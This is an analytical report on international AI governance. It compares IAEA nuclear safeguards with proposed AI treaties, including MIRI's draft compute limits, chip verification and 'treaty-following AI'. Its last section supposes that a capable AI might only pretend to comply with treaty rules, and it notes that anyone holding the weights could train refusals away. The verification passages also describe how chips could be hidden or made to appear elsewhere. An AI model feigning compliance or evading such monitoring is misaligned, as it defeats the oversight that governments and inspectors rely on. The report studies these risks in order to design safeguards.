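The IAEA assumes that a state could make a bomb from 8 kg of plutonium. One missing kilogram may be a measuring error, but repeated shortfalls would be alarming because they could add up to that amount. Such shortfalls can also have an innocent cause. In 1994 it emerged that about 70 kg of plutonium had gradually built up inside equipment at a Japanese fuel plant.

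This method fails if a state hides a whole plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had done some of its work on a bomb in undeclared buildings at a site they visited regularly. The IAEA then wrote an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice. More than 140 states have accepted it, but it is voluntary.

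If inspectors find a breach, the director general reports it to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The board can call on the state to correct the breach, and it reports the case to the Security Council. The IAEA can withdraw its technical help, but only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every country. The Council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are the nuclear-weapon states.

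An AI treaty that copied this procedure would have a serious gap, because nearly all frontier developers are based in the United States and China, and either country could veto any penalty against itself.

### How the bargain has turned out

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Only India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built their first weapons since the NPT took effect, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the treaty in 1991.

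The treaty is not the only reason more states didn't build nuclear weapons. Japan, West Germany and South Korea had American military protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard to stop their weapons programmes. States with no interest in nuclear weapons were also the most likely to join the treaty. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 statistical study, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

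**North Korea** joined the treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its plutonium declaration did not match their samples, and the Board of Governors reported it to the Security Council the next year. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003. Article X allows a party to leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The Council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme in October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

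A party to an AI treaty could similarly buy chips as a member and then leave. The treaty could require it to return the chips or let the supplier disable them, but nobody could take back model weights it had copied.

**Iran** has remained a party, but it hid an enrichment plant at Natanz until an opposition group revealed it in 2002. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran accepted strict limits and close inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran then exceeded them. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

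On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was. A larger war followed in 2026, and in November regional governments were trying to prevent all-out fighting from resuming, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Inspectors had warned governments about Iran for years, but those governments found no lasting way to act together on the warnings.

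**India** never joined the treaty. In 1974 it tested its first bomb, made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their controls, and in 1992 the group agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to states that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. In 2008 the United States urged the group to make an exception for India, and it did. India opened 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection and kept the others for its own purposes. It got most of the benefit of Article IV without giving up its weapons. The American government wanted India as a partner against China, and reactor makers wanted to sell to it. Rich or useful countries can negotiate their way out of a rule, as the United States also did when it got its companies exempted from the global minimum tax.

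The nuclear-weapon states have cut the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but they are modernising the warheads that remain. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. On 19 November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia agreed only to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

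Non-nuclear states have good reason to feel cheated by this. Yet they agreed to make the treaty permanent in 1995, probably because they also benefit when their neighbours don't acquire nuclear weapons. An AI treaty might survive similar unfairness if it protected its weaker members from one another, but it would protect them much less from a danger that came mainly from the exempt states.

### Three proposals for AI

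| Proposal | What companies could do | What they would owe | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | Buy AI chips and export, if their country is certified | Compliance with a national regulator that meets international standards | The regulator, backed by other states' trade bans |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Train above a compute threshold, unless auditors find unacceptable risk | Audits of models, security and governance | A network of AI safety institutes able to pause development |
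| Framework convention | Continue as before until states add protocols | Nothing directly at first | Whoever the protocols appoint |

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes **jurisdictional certification**, in which an international organisation would set standards and certify countries whose laws and regulators met them. National regulators would oversee companies. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to export specialised chips to them. The chip rule resembles Article III of the NPT, but the proposal draws at least as much on how international bodies regulate aviation and shipping and combat money laundering.

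Aviation shows how this affects companies. In May 2021 the American regulator found that its Mexican counterpart no longer met international standards. Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until September 2023, however well they maintained their own aircraft. The restriction gave them a strong reason to demand a better regulator. A developer in an uncertified country would be in the same position and would have no claim of its own against the certifying body.

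The import ban would be at least as hard to apply as the abandoned ban on electronics cleaned with CFCs. A ban on exporting chips would be easier to apply, but the United States and its allies would mostly control it.

**The Conditional AI Safety Treaty.** The plan that Scholefield and colleagues published in 2025 would require audits of training above the threshold and allow the institutes to pause it. They also compared the thresholds in earlier proposals for international agreements. These range from 10²¹ FLOP, in a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵ FLOP, from the campaign group PauseAI. Trager and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ FLOP.

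The choice of threshold would decide which developers needed an audit. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, so the lowest threshold would cover models trained with less than a three-hundredth of that compute, including many by universities. The highest would still have covered GPT-4 in 2023, which took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties review their threshold at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, argue for a review as often as every couple of months.

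The auditors would have a harder job than IAEA inspectors, who know how much plutonium makes a bomb. Britain's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. A model may also answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Luca Righetti, a researcher on AI risk, therefore suggests starting from evidence that would persuade policymakers to pause development, such as a randomised trial testing whether a model helps non-experts with the relevant tasks. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that a model is safe before they continue.

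When the evidence is unclear, Righetti's approach lets the developer go ahead, while Miotti and Wasil's stops it. A treaty would have to choose between them. Letting the developer go ahead seems reasonable for most models, and stopping it for those whose failure could be catastrophic. Under either approach, the developer should have a quick appeal, since a mistaken pause could cost it billions.

States could start with a framework convention, which sets out principles and establishes a regular conference, and add protocols with specific duties later. On ozone, the Vienna Convention of 1985 required little besides research and cooperation, but its parties adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later. The climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which took effect only in 2005 and which the United States never ratified. This method lets governments start talking before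 they agree on limits, but it doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed such a convention for AI in 2024, with three levels of risk. According to Scholefield and colleagues, it would let only an international joint laboratory develop systems above the "tolerable" level, and nobody could develop those above the "unacceptable" level until adequate controls existed. Private companies would lose their most advanced work to the laboratory. The NPT requires no comparable transfer. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

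### Does the nuclear model fit?

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" point out that the agency deals with states and a slow-moving industry. About half of the states with safeguards agreements have little or no nuclear material, and a reactor takes years to build. Private companies own most AI, which has millions of customers and changes every few months.

The commercial part of this objection is the weaker one. Companies also run many nuclear plants and guard their secrets closely. Urenco, a partly private European firm, enriches uranium in centrifuges whose design its competitors and some governments want. In 1983 the countries that used this technology agreed with the IAEA on short visits to the centrifuge halls at unpredictable times, so that inspectors could look for forbidden equipment without studying the machines at length. More than 1,000 nuclear facilities and other locations are under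 safeguards, and frontier AI involves fewer important sites.

Slowness is a bigger problem. The IAEA's board took more than three years after the discovery of Natanz to refer Iran to the Security Council, and the agency took six years after the Gulf War to write its Additional Protocol. An AI body that moved at that pace would be too late to stop most training runs.

AI inspectors also have no equivalent of the plutonium calculation for model weights. Plutonium that leaves one plant must be somewhere else, but a thief can copy weights without removing anything from the developer's computers. Inspectors could count chips as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium, and check how the owners use them. For weights, they could only check how well the developer guards them.

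The exemption for nuclear-weapon states seems the worst part of the model to copy. Most NPT inspections take place in countries without nuclear weapons. In AI, that would mean inspecting Norway and Kenya while leaving oversight of OpenAI and DeepSeek to their own governments. Trager and colleagues avoid this by applying one standard to every country, but the United States and China would have to accept it.

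The United States and the Soviet Union accepted each other's inspectors when both had something to gain. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a factory in Magna, Utah, owned by the private company Hercules, for thirteen years, while American inspectors did the same at a Soviet factory in Votkinsk. Inspecting a data centre could expose more secrets than watching a factory gate, but a similar exchange between the United States and China would cover the most important sites.

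### Calls for an AI institution

The governments of Norway and Finland want something closer to the IAEA. On 21 September 2026 they launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) with 22 first signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore and the president of the European Commission. The statement asks companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

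Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The text gives it fewer powers than that comparison suggests. It could call a meeting about a dangerous model, but the text does not mention a right of entry for inspectors, penalties or a power to stop training runs. The statement is also not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* cites the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, as saying that 32 states and the Commission had signed by November.

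Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch objected that a global agreement would take years, during which companies could carry on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. He is right that governments needn't wait for a treaty. But national enforcement would do little for Kenya or Moldova, which have no frontier developers to prosecute.

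Singapore went further on 26 September, when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He also suggested an institution with some of the functions of the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the superpowers' rivalry and the money at stake. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also asked for a common legal framework. Neither speech amounts to a draft that other governments could negotiate.

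At the summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a more modest request, calling on states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", dpa-AFX reports. He wants it within a year, with independent testing of advanced models and cross-border reports of serious incidents, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. The article found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, as Gill explained before the summit. It would help countries build their own safety systems. Low-income countries need this help, since they have six cyber incident response teams between them, compared with 500 in high-income countries, according to figures Gill cited. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will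 have to pursue the idea.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejects such plans. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which his government calls super intelligence, or SI. But earlier that month he had told CBS News that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not put America far behind, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). On 20 November he said that the United States and China could set up safeguards together. He seems to object less to a deal with China, the only rival he takes seriously, than to rules that many other countries would help to write.

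China speaks much more warmly of global governance. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and in the summer of 2026 President Xi Jinping called for more laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Yet China did not sign the Norwegian-Finnish call, and it did not sign the Paris Call at its launch. Its general support for cooperation has so far created no international obligations for its developers, though they face detailed domestic rules.

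The United States and China have moved slowly towards talks on AI. In May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). At a summit in Washington in September, they formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, outlined exchanges on testing models before release and on reporting serious incidents, but did not say whether the channel was working (VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026)).

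Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Washington had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China only days before the meeting. The day after it, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action autonomously. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

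BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety. The other accounts don't mention one, and it would be unwise to rely on the claim without an official text. Even Bessent's version concerns armed forces and places no duty on developers.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The incident channel is a more realistic start, but the two governments' September statements did not define an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end. The channel would matter most in a case described by Christopher LaRoche, a researcher. If an American AI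 agent broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need a way to convince Beijing that it had not ordered an attack.

The nuclear accident convention that states adopted in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, is a better model for reporting AI incidents than the NPT. It obliges each party to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. It expressly covers plants that belong to companies under a party's jurisdiction, and both the United States and China have joined it. An AI version would require little inspection and no limits on training, but it would need national laws that make developers report to their governments within hours or days. Governments can't use a hotline to warn each other about an incident that the developer hasn't yet reported to them, and OpenAI took about a month to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion after documenting it.

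A fuller treaty would probably also have to start with the two leading powers. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the NPT in August 1967 because both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, especially West Germany. The treaty opened for signature less than a year later. The United States and China may find that they share a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and smaller states. Other governments would then have to insist on rules for American and Chinese developers too, and their best opportunity to do so would be before signing the treaty themselves.

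## A draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

The fullest draft of an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. The draft would stop companies from training more capable general-purpose models, possibly for decades, and would put the same limits on American and Chinese developers as on everyone else. Developers would have heavy duties and no rights that they could enforce themselves.

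The draft treaty has two versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same numerical limits but changes who is in charge. MIRI's researchers call these limits best guesses.

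In the book version, an International Superintelligence Agency runs the treaty, and a council of 15 states decides most matters by majority. Scher and colleagues instead give control to a council that starts with only the United States and China, which must agree on every decision. They argue that no agreement could work without these two governments, and that a small council can react quickly. But either government could veto a challenge inspection of its own sites, which no single member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can do. Together, the two could also amend the treaty for all other members.

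### The limits on training

Both versions ban artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can predict before training whether a model will be able to do that, so the draft limits compute instead:

- A developer can train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without telling anyone.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, its government must report the run in advance, hand over the training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data.
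- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Further training of a model that already exists is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

In the book version, a developer can go ahead with a reported run if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period repeatedly. In Scher and colleagues' version, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing at the data centre, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.

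Many companies had already trained models with more compute than the cap allows. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 such models, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would let their owners keep running them. MIRI's researchers set the cap low because developers keep getting better models out of the same compute.

The draft also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. This would include a company that trained an oversized weather model, unless it had one of the draft's exemptions for safe uses. The presumption is harsh because the draft allows governments to use force against attempts to build superintelligence.

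### Sixteen chips and two years

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a registered and monitored facility. Suppose a company stays just within the limit by buying exactly 16, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the chips use low-precision arithmetic and run at half their maximum speed, each performs about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second:

16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.582 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

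10²⁴ ÷ (1.582 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.32 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

Few people would wait that long. But the same 16 chips would pass the reporting threshold in about a week and the limit for modifying an existing model in 73 days. The registration limit therefore hinders training a large new model much more than retraining one whose weights are already public.

The company could save time by buying more chips and spreading them out. Twenty-four such clusters, each in its own building, would cost about $12 million and could reach the cap in a month if they worked together without losing speed. The draft counts linked clusters as one, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would first have to discover the link.

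Better algorithms would also shorten training time. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to train a given model falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 16 chips two years to train today would take the same chips eight months if training began a year from now, and 27 days if it began in three years.

### A ban on research

The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. The book version restricts research into any improvement in the methods used to create frontier models, more efficient AI chips, and forms of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues narrow this to work that would bring superintelligence materially closer or undermine verification. An international office would sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must ban. Nobody could fund, publish or teach banned research.

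Governments would have to punish researchers who broke these rules. Foreign officials could interview AI researchers and track where they work, and auditors could be based at former AI companies. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They also suggest that governments consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity.

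The closest precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret even if a private person discovers it. American courts have never settled whether this violates free speech. The government sued a magazine in 1979 to stop it from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case. A ban on AI research would affect far more people and would probably face an early court challenge.

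### What developers would lose and keep

| | What a developer loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Smaller runs, with approval above 10²² |
| Existing models | Further training above 10²³ FLOP | Running and selling them |
| Chips | Unmonitored use, and the freedom to move or scrap them | Ownership, and remote use if the chips have to move |
| Research | Work on better general-purpose AI | Work on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease |
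| Trade secrets | Secrecy of code and data from inspectors | Rules against copying and leaks |

Even the right to run existing models is conditional. If inspectors can't tell what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off.

The draft's articles don't provide for compensation. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips or subsidise electricity for owners who move them to monitored sites. They add that the American constitution would require the US government to pay for any chips it seized. But most of a frontier developer's value lies in the models that investors expect it to build, and a government that merely forbids an activity often owes nothing for lost profits. The draft doesn't mention investment treaties either, so a foreign owner of a data centre might still bring a claim under one. Governments would do better to settle questions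 of compensation in advance.

A developer also couldn't appeal if the inspectorate refused a training run or ordered a pause. Only its government could object. NORI, the seabed mining contractor, had more protection, because it could ask judges whether its regulator was treating it fairly.

### Finding the chips

Governments would have to find the chips before they could monitor them. Scher and colleagues propose that governments start with the largest clusters, using sales records, satellite images, electricity data and interviews with the people who build data centres.

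| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time it needs to reach the training cap | When governments should have found it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The timetable is sensible because governments would find most clusters before their owners could use them to reach the cap. But the treaty text gives every party only 120 days to register and consolidate all its clusters, so a government that kept to the timetable would be in breach for most of the first two years.

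Hidden chips are the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors can always cut the power to a monitored site as a last resort, and that governments can stop production at factories they can't monitor. Inspectors and governments have no fallback for chips that nobody has found. The smallest sites that satellites reliably detect are roughly 600 times the draft's registration limit.

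Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. It attributed 1.1 million of them to China as a whole, and the other 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Most are probably in ordinary use, but 1,000 of them could reach the training cap in 12 days. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and the Chinese government may not know where they all are.

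### Checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they have to distinguish illegal training from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to check, three that rely on equipment and three that rely on people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds others, including limits on the connections between chips.

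| Method | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Available now |
| Informants, interviews and spying | People reveal hidden sites or false records | Available now, but reliability is uncertain |
| Slow connections | Chips can answer users but can't exchange data fast enough to train together | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
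| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job | Needs development, and new hardware for the strongest versions |
| Power sensors and reruns | Inspectors compare power use with the declared work and repeat part of it | Needs new sensors and computers that both sides trust |
| Security features inside chips | Chips record their work or prove where they are | Perhaps two to five years for secure versions |

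Slowing the connections between groups of chips looks like the most useful early measure. Inspectors could let 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but connect the group to the outside world only by a slow cable. The cable could carry text answers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model jointly with other groups. The inspectors would not need to see the company's code.

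Inspectors could also ask the owner to account for every hour of chip time. They would repeat a sample of the declared jobs on a computer that both governments trusted and check whether enough unexplained hours remained for an illegal run. The trusted computer would be hard to build because each government would suspect the other of tampering with it.

Chips could prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. But each chip would sign its answers with a secret digital key, and someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere. Current chips are probably not secure enough to stop a determined government from extracting the key.

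In both reports, most of the technical methods need more research before governments can depend on them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, while the MIRI draft starts at 16 chips. MIRI's researchers would reduce this gap by moving clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips into larger monitored centres. So a treaty signed now would have to rely on permanent on-site inspectors, with chips switched off wherever the inspectors couldn't be sure. It would be workable but expensive, and governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their most valuable data centres.

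Under the draft treaty, inspectors were expected to concentrate on training, because in August 2025 existing models didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. The draft acknowledges that it would be far harder to check whether a model already in use was doing forbidden research. Models have improved a good deal since then, so inspectors would probably need to check both training and use.

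### Protecting informants

A secret training project needs engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom might report it. The draft forbids governments and employers from punishing people who report such a project in good faith, and cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them. It also protects their families and requires the parties to offer them asylum. Nuclear inspectors have no comparable rules for their informants.

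An engineer in a military laboratory would have to leave the country to get asylum. If her government imprisoned her first, it would breach the treaty, but under Scher and colleagues' version China or the United States could block any finding against itself. Asylum would therefore help people who can travel much more than those who can't. Scher and colleagues also considered paying informants, but worried that governments would see this as bribing their citizens to betray them.

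### From a question to an airstrike

A government that suspects another of cheating first asks for an explanation. The accused state must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the council can order a challenge inspection, and the state must open the site within 24 hours. Each party can face up to 20 of these inspections a year. The council can then demand more monitoring, order the state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

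If these steps fail, any party may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military attacks on data centres. A party can take them against any country, including one that never joined the treaty. It needs "credible evidence" and must act proportionately, but it doesn't need the council's permission. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not annex territory or try to change the target country's government. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the attack afterwards.

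Scher and colleagues defend this article by arguing that states would threaten force anyway, and that written rules would make the threat clearer and harder to abuse. They cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025.

The legal argument for using force is weak. It relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments extend this right to attacks that are about to happen, but a training run is not an attack, and its danger may be years away. A treaty also can't remove the legal protection of a state that hasn't joined it. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

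The precedents are also discouraging in practice. Iraq responded to the 1981 attack with a larger secret programme, and inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the 2025 strikes. An attack on a data centre might destroy the chips but leave copies of the weights elsewhere, and it could end the inspections that would have found those copies.

The review also could not restrain the strongest members. Under Scher and colleagues' version, if the United States bombed a data centre without good reason, it could veto the council's criticism. The 15-member council in the book version could criticise the attack by majority vote but could not stop it.

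### Leaving the treaty

A party can withdraw on 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it must hand over or disable all its registered chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. Other states may still use force against it afterwards.

These terms might stop a small country from leaving the treaty and then building what it forbids, as North Korea did with nuclear weapons. But if the United States or China withdrew in order to build superintelligence, it would be very unlikely to surrender its data centres first. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips. A government that accepted such a switch would let a rival disable computers that its hospitals and banks might depend on.

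### Objections and replies

**The leading states will refuse.** Scher and colleagues agree that the political will doesn't exist, but think leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger. They suggest working up to the treaty in stages, beginning with joint declarations, secure lines of communication and notice of large training runs. The incident channel the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 would fit among these early steps. But they wouldn't commit either government to the later stages, and both still want to lead in AI.

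They also explain why it wouldn't be enough for one country to stop alone. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

**Enforcement could start a war.** The treaty's proponents reply that force is a last resort and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify extreme measures. This would be persuasive if the 10% were well established and the treaty removed most of it, but the figure comes from expert opinion, which varies widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms humans at everything, so most put the chance below 10%. A government would also have to weigh the chance that attacking a Chinese or American data centre would lead to nuclear war. The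 no-retaliation promise offers little reassurance, because the country under attack might not believe that the attacker would stop at data centres.

**Secret projects would continue.** The authors reply that a large project leaves too many traces to stay hidden from rival intelligence agencies. This is plausible for the data centres that train today's leading models. It is much less plausible for a few researchers trying a new approach to AI on ordinary computers, which the authors admit would be hard to detect. The treaty could therefore delay superintelligence without reliably preventing it.

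**Governments would abuse the surveillance.** Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but think the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, could hold power permanently. That comparison depends on whether anyone can build and control such a system. The surveillance, however, would begin as soon as the treaty took effect, and a government could use its list of AI researchers to harass critics. The draft has confidentiality rules but gives researchers no right to challenge orders in court. Adding that right would have few drawbacks, and courts could hear sensitive evidence in private.

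**The world would lose the benefits of better AI.** The paper acknowledges this loss, but notes that people could keep using current models and companies could still develop systems for medicine or self-driving cars. But many specialised tools depend on general-purpose models, so progress in medicine would probably slow too. This would matter more the longer the halt lasted, and the draft sets no end date. The paper proposes lifting the restrictions after researchers have had years of success in making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, but governments might never agree that this had happened.

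**States could wait until the danger is clearer.** The paper's reply to this objection is its strongest. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to control every copy and every use of it, which is much harder than preventing one large training run. Chips will also be more widespread by then. Even a government that rejects a halt today has reason to start locating chips and developing inspection methods, since both take years and would be useful for a milder treaty.

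### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Governments could also try to build treaty compliance into AI systems. In 2025 the legal researchers Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi proposed "treaty-following AI", agents that obey their users except when an instruction would breach a particular treaty.

States would first agree on which treaty AI agents must follow and how to interpret it. Developers would train the agents to recognise and refuse forbidden tasks, and each state would promise to use only such agents for certain kinds of work. If an official asked an agent to plan an unregistered training run or falsify a chip register, the agent would refuse.

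This could become more useful as agents replace human staff. If a secret project replaced all but 20 of its 500 engineers with thousands of obedient agents, its possible informants would fall from 500 to 20. If the agents refused to take part, the government would have to hire more people, which would make a leak more likely.

Treaties are often vague, however, and governments would disagree about what the agent should refuse. A body that both sides accepted would have to rule on this, or each government would train its agents on its own interpretation. Inspectors would also have to check that the agent in use was the one they had tested. Secure areas inside chips could help by confirming that the weights were identical, but these areas may not withstand tampering by a government.

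*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that developers could probably make current systems follow agreed principles of this kind after a few years of research. Doing the same for much more capable systems might be extremely difficult, because a system that pursued its own goals might only pretend to comply. In that case, treaty-following AI would not protect against the danger that worries MIRI most.

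It also wouldn't bind people who did the forbidden work themselves, or states and companies that had never accepted the treaty. Anyone with a copy of an agent's weights could train it to stop refusing. That usually takes far less than 10²² FLOP, so even MIRI's draft wouldn't require anyone to report it.
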